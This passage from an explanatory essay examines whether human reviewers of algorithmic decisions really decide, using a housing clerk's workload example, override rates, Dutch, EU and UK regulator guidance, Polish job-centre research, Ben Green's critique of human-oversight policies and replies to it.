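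If she takes the files in random order and reads each one properly, she will get through about 40. Reading them takes 400 minutes, and writing memos about the four mistakes she can expect to find takes another 80. She has to confirm the other 200 files unread, including 20 that are wrong. The table shows what happens if the office changes only one thing. It leaves out the few seconds it takes to click "confirm".

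| What the office changes | Files read | Mistakes corrected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 4 |
| Six clerks share the files | 240 | 24 |
| The clerk can see only the score | 0 | 0 |
| She no longer has to write memos | 48 | About 5 |
| Each disagreement counts against her at her annual review | Up to 48 | Possibly 0 |

Giving the clerk more time makes the largest difference, but only because she can open the file. If she saw only the score, more time would not help her find a mistake. Abolishing the memos achieves little here because she is mainly short of time. The memos would matter more to a clerk who had time to read everything but did not want to stay late.

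In the last row, the clerk reads more files than she did at the start, because she writes no memos. She notices about five mistakes but confirms them to protect her record. A log of her reading time would make her look like a careful reviewer.

An average of two minutes per file can also mislead. If the program recommended refusing only 40 of the 240 applicants, the clerk could read those 40 files and approve the rest unread. She would then have decided every refusal herself, despite reading only a sixth of the files. An investigator should therefore measure the time spent on the decisions that hurt people.

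The override rate alone cannot show whether the person decides. A clerk who corrects four of 240 files may have missed 20 other mistakes, or may have checked every file carefully and found the only four. The Dutch draft therefore treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

A high rate of intervention is not reassuring either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, states in its self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a faulty design and should not go into use until it is fixed. This is hard to reconcile with Wagner's view that reviewers should disagree regularly. An organisation would fail Wagner's test if its program were excellent but might pass if it were poor.

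### Which criteria are necessary?

A reviewer cannot really decide a case unless she can change the result before it takes effect, has information that could reveal a mistake, and has enough time and skill to understand and use that information. How much time and skill she needs depends on the task.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a reviewer can meet all of them and still click "confirm" without thinking. They are therefore more useful for showing that a person did not decide than that she did.

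Wagner's other criteria are only suggestive:

- Heavy liability may mean that the organisation wants someone to blame, but surgeons also carry heavy liability and nobody doubts that they decide.
- A moderator with an excellent counsellor and three seconds per post is still not deciding much.
- A caseworker may have to fit her answers into an awkward form and yet settle the outcome herself, as some Polish clerks could by choosing which answers to enter.
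- Rare disagreement may mean that the program is usually right.

The threat of consequences for disagreeing deserves more weight than legal liability in general. The Dutch draft cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska on the Polish job centres, where clerks were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. One client adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Clerks had the formal power to disagree with the result, but using it felt dangerous and they rarely did.

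An organisation can satisfy every criterion on paper. It can make the software keep each file on the screen for ten minutes while the clerk answers emails. It can certify clerks as competent after an hour of training videos and count a helpline as support. It can promise in its staff handbook not to punish honest mistakes, and consult clerks about the system's design by asking which colour they prefer for low scores. It can put a link to the full file on every screen without checking whether anyone opens it. If a regulator watches the override rate, managers can ask each clerk for a few disagreements a week, and the clerks will pick cases where the result hardly matters.

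Testing the reviewers is harder to fake. The Dutch draft, the EDPS's list and the ICO's *Human review* all suggest some form of planted error, in which the organisation gives reviewers a wrong result to see whether they notice. The clerk with 240 files would miss most of these errors. An organisation could still cheat by telling staff which files are tests, so someone from outside should choose the test files.

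### The records an outsider would need

A regulator or court could check most of this if the organisation kept the following records:

- when the program produced its result, when the reviewer opened the file, which documents she looked at and when she decided
- how many files each reviewer received per shift, and what other work she had
- what the reviewer's screen showed at the time, and which version of the program was running
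- her reasons for a sample of decisions, including ones where she agreed with the program
- how often reviewers disagreed, with separate figures for favourable and unfavourable results
- how reviewers did on planted errors, and what they decided in similar cases without seeing the output
- the instructions, training material and performance targets, and what happened to staff who disagreed
- complaints and appeals, and how many succeeded

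The EDPS recommends many of these measures, including sampling perhaps 10 per cent of the decision logs, covering both positive and negative results. It also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, which is easy to check. The ICO wants organisations to record what reviewers considered as well as what they decided.

The Dutch regulator warned that monitoring can discourage reviewers from openly questioning the program. The Polish handbook seems to have had this effect. An organisation can reduce the risk by telling staff that it will use the recorded figures to judge the system. But a clerk may not believe this, especially if her manager can see her name next to each disagreement. It would help to give managers only team totals and to show individual logs only to an auditor.

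Organisations that review people's cases every day may still lack this evidence. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses software to select taxpayers for checks. According to its published response to the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The regulator asked for a plan to comply by 1 December 2025.

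### Ben Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All 41 rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that most research shows they can't, so better records would not resolve Green's objection.

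People often defer to a program even when other evidence contradicts it. When they overrule it, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants and so detaining more people. Explaining a recommendation can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces excessive trust but does not eliminate it.

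An office usually adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot the program's errors. Checking its predictions can be harder for them than making their own.

Green's second argument is that human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will be arrested again, but still allowed judges to consider its score when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

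The reviewer also becomes easy to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who used it.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing. If the agency planned to have staff review the results, it would need evidence that they could do so effectively and that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would then publish its justification, and the public would have to review and approve it through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

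To catch all 24 mistakes, the housing office's six clerks must spend ten minutes reading each file, as they would without the program. If the office wants to save that time, it has to show that the program is good enough to decide most cases alone. The clerk who confirms 200 files without reading them lets the office avoid showing this.

Dutch practice already combines the two approaches. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that authorities may select people for checks automatically without a specific law, provided that they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and that meaningful human intervention follows the selection. The first condition resembles Green's review before use. The second gives a reviewer the legitimising role that Green criticises, and the tax authority could not always show that its staff had met this condition.

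One reply is to improve the reviewers instead of relying on them less. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) accepts that human oversight can fail and even make things worse. She argues that organisations should assess their reviewers' qualifications and performance as part of the impact assessments they already carry out for risky data processing. She also argues that they should tell people in every case that they use automation and how far a person was involved. That would remove much of the advantage of adding a nominal reviewer.

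Green concedes that better design may help. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their computer program's errors. People can also do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Green says it is an open empirical question how far such methods can improve review.

Another reply is that much of the evidence concerns predictions, and a reviewer does more than predict. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a program marks a warehouse employee as underperforming because he clocked in late, but a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. When an algorithm lacks relevant information, Green proposes changing it or no longer using it. That works for factors the designers can list in advance, such as income, but is less convincing for the dentist's appointment, the police closure at the airport or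 the job promised to a carpenter, because nobody can list every fact that might matter.

Review before use also has limits. An agency can fill in a standard justification as mechanically as a clerk confirms a score, and few members of the public will read it. A system that passes may get worse later, so the law would have to require a new review whenever the program or the workload changes. The evidence Green demands can come only from a trial, and in Austria the regulator's ban cut the trial short.

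Green's proposal is also designed for governments. Voters can reasonably expect a say in how a public employment service sorts jobseekers, but it is less clear who would approve Uber's fraud software or Cigna's list of diagnoses. A regulator could review such systems before use, though it would need far more staff than most data protection authorities have. Until regulators do this, a driver or patient will usually have to challenge the decision afterwards, which requires the reviewer's records.
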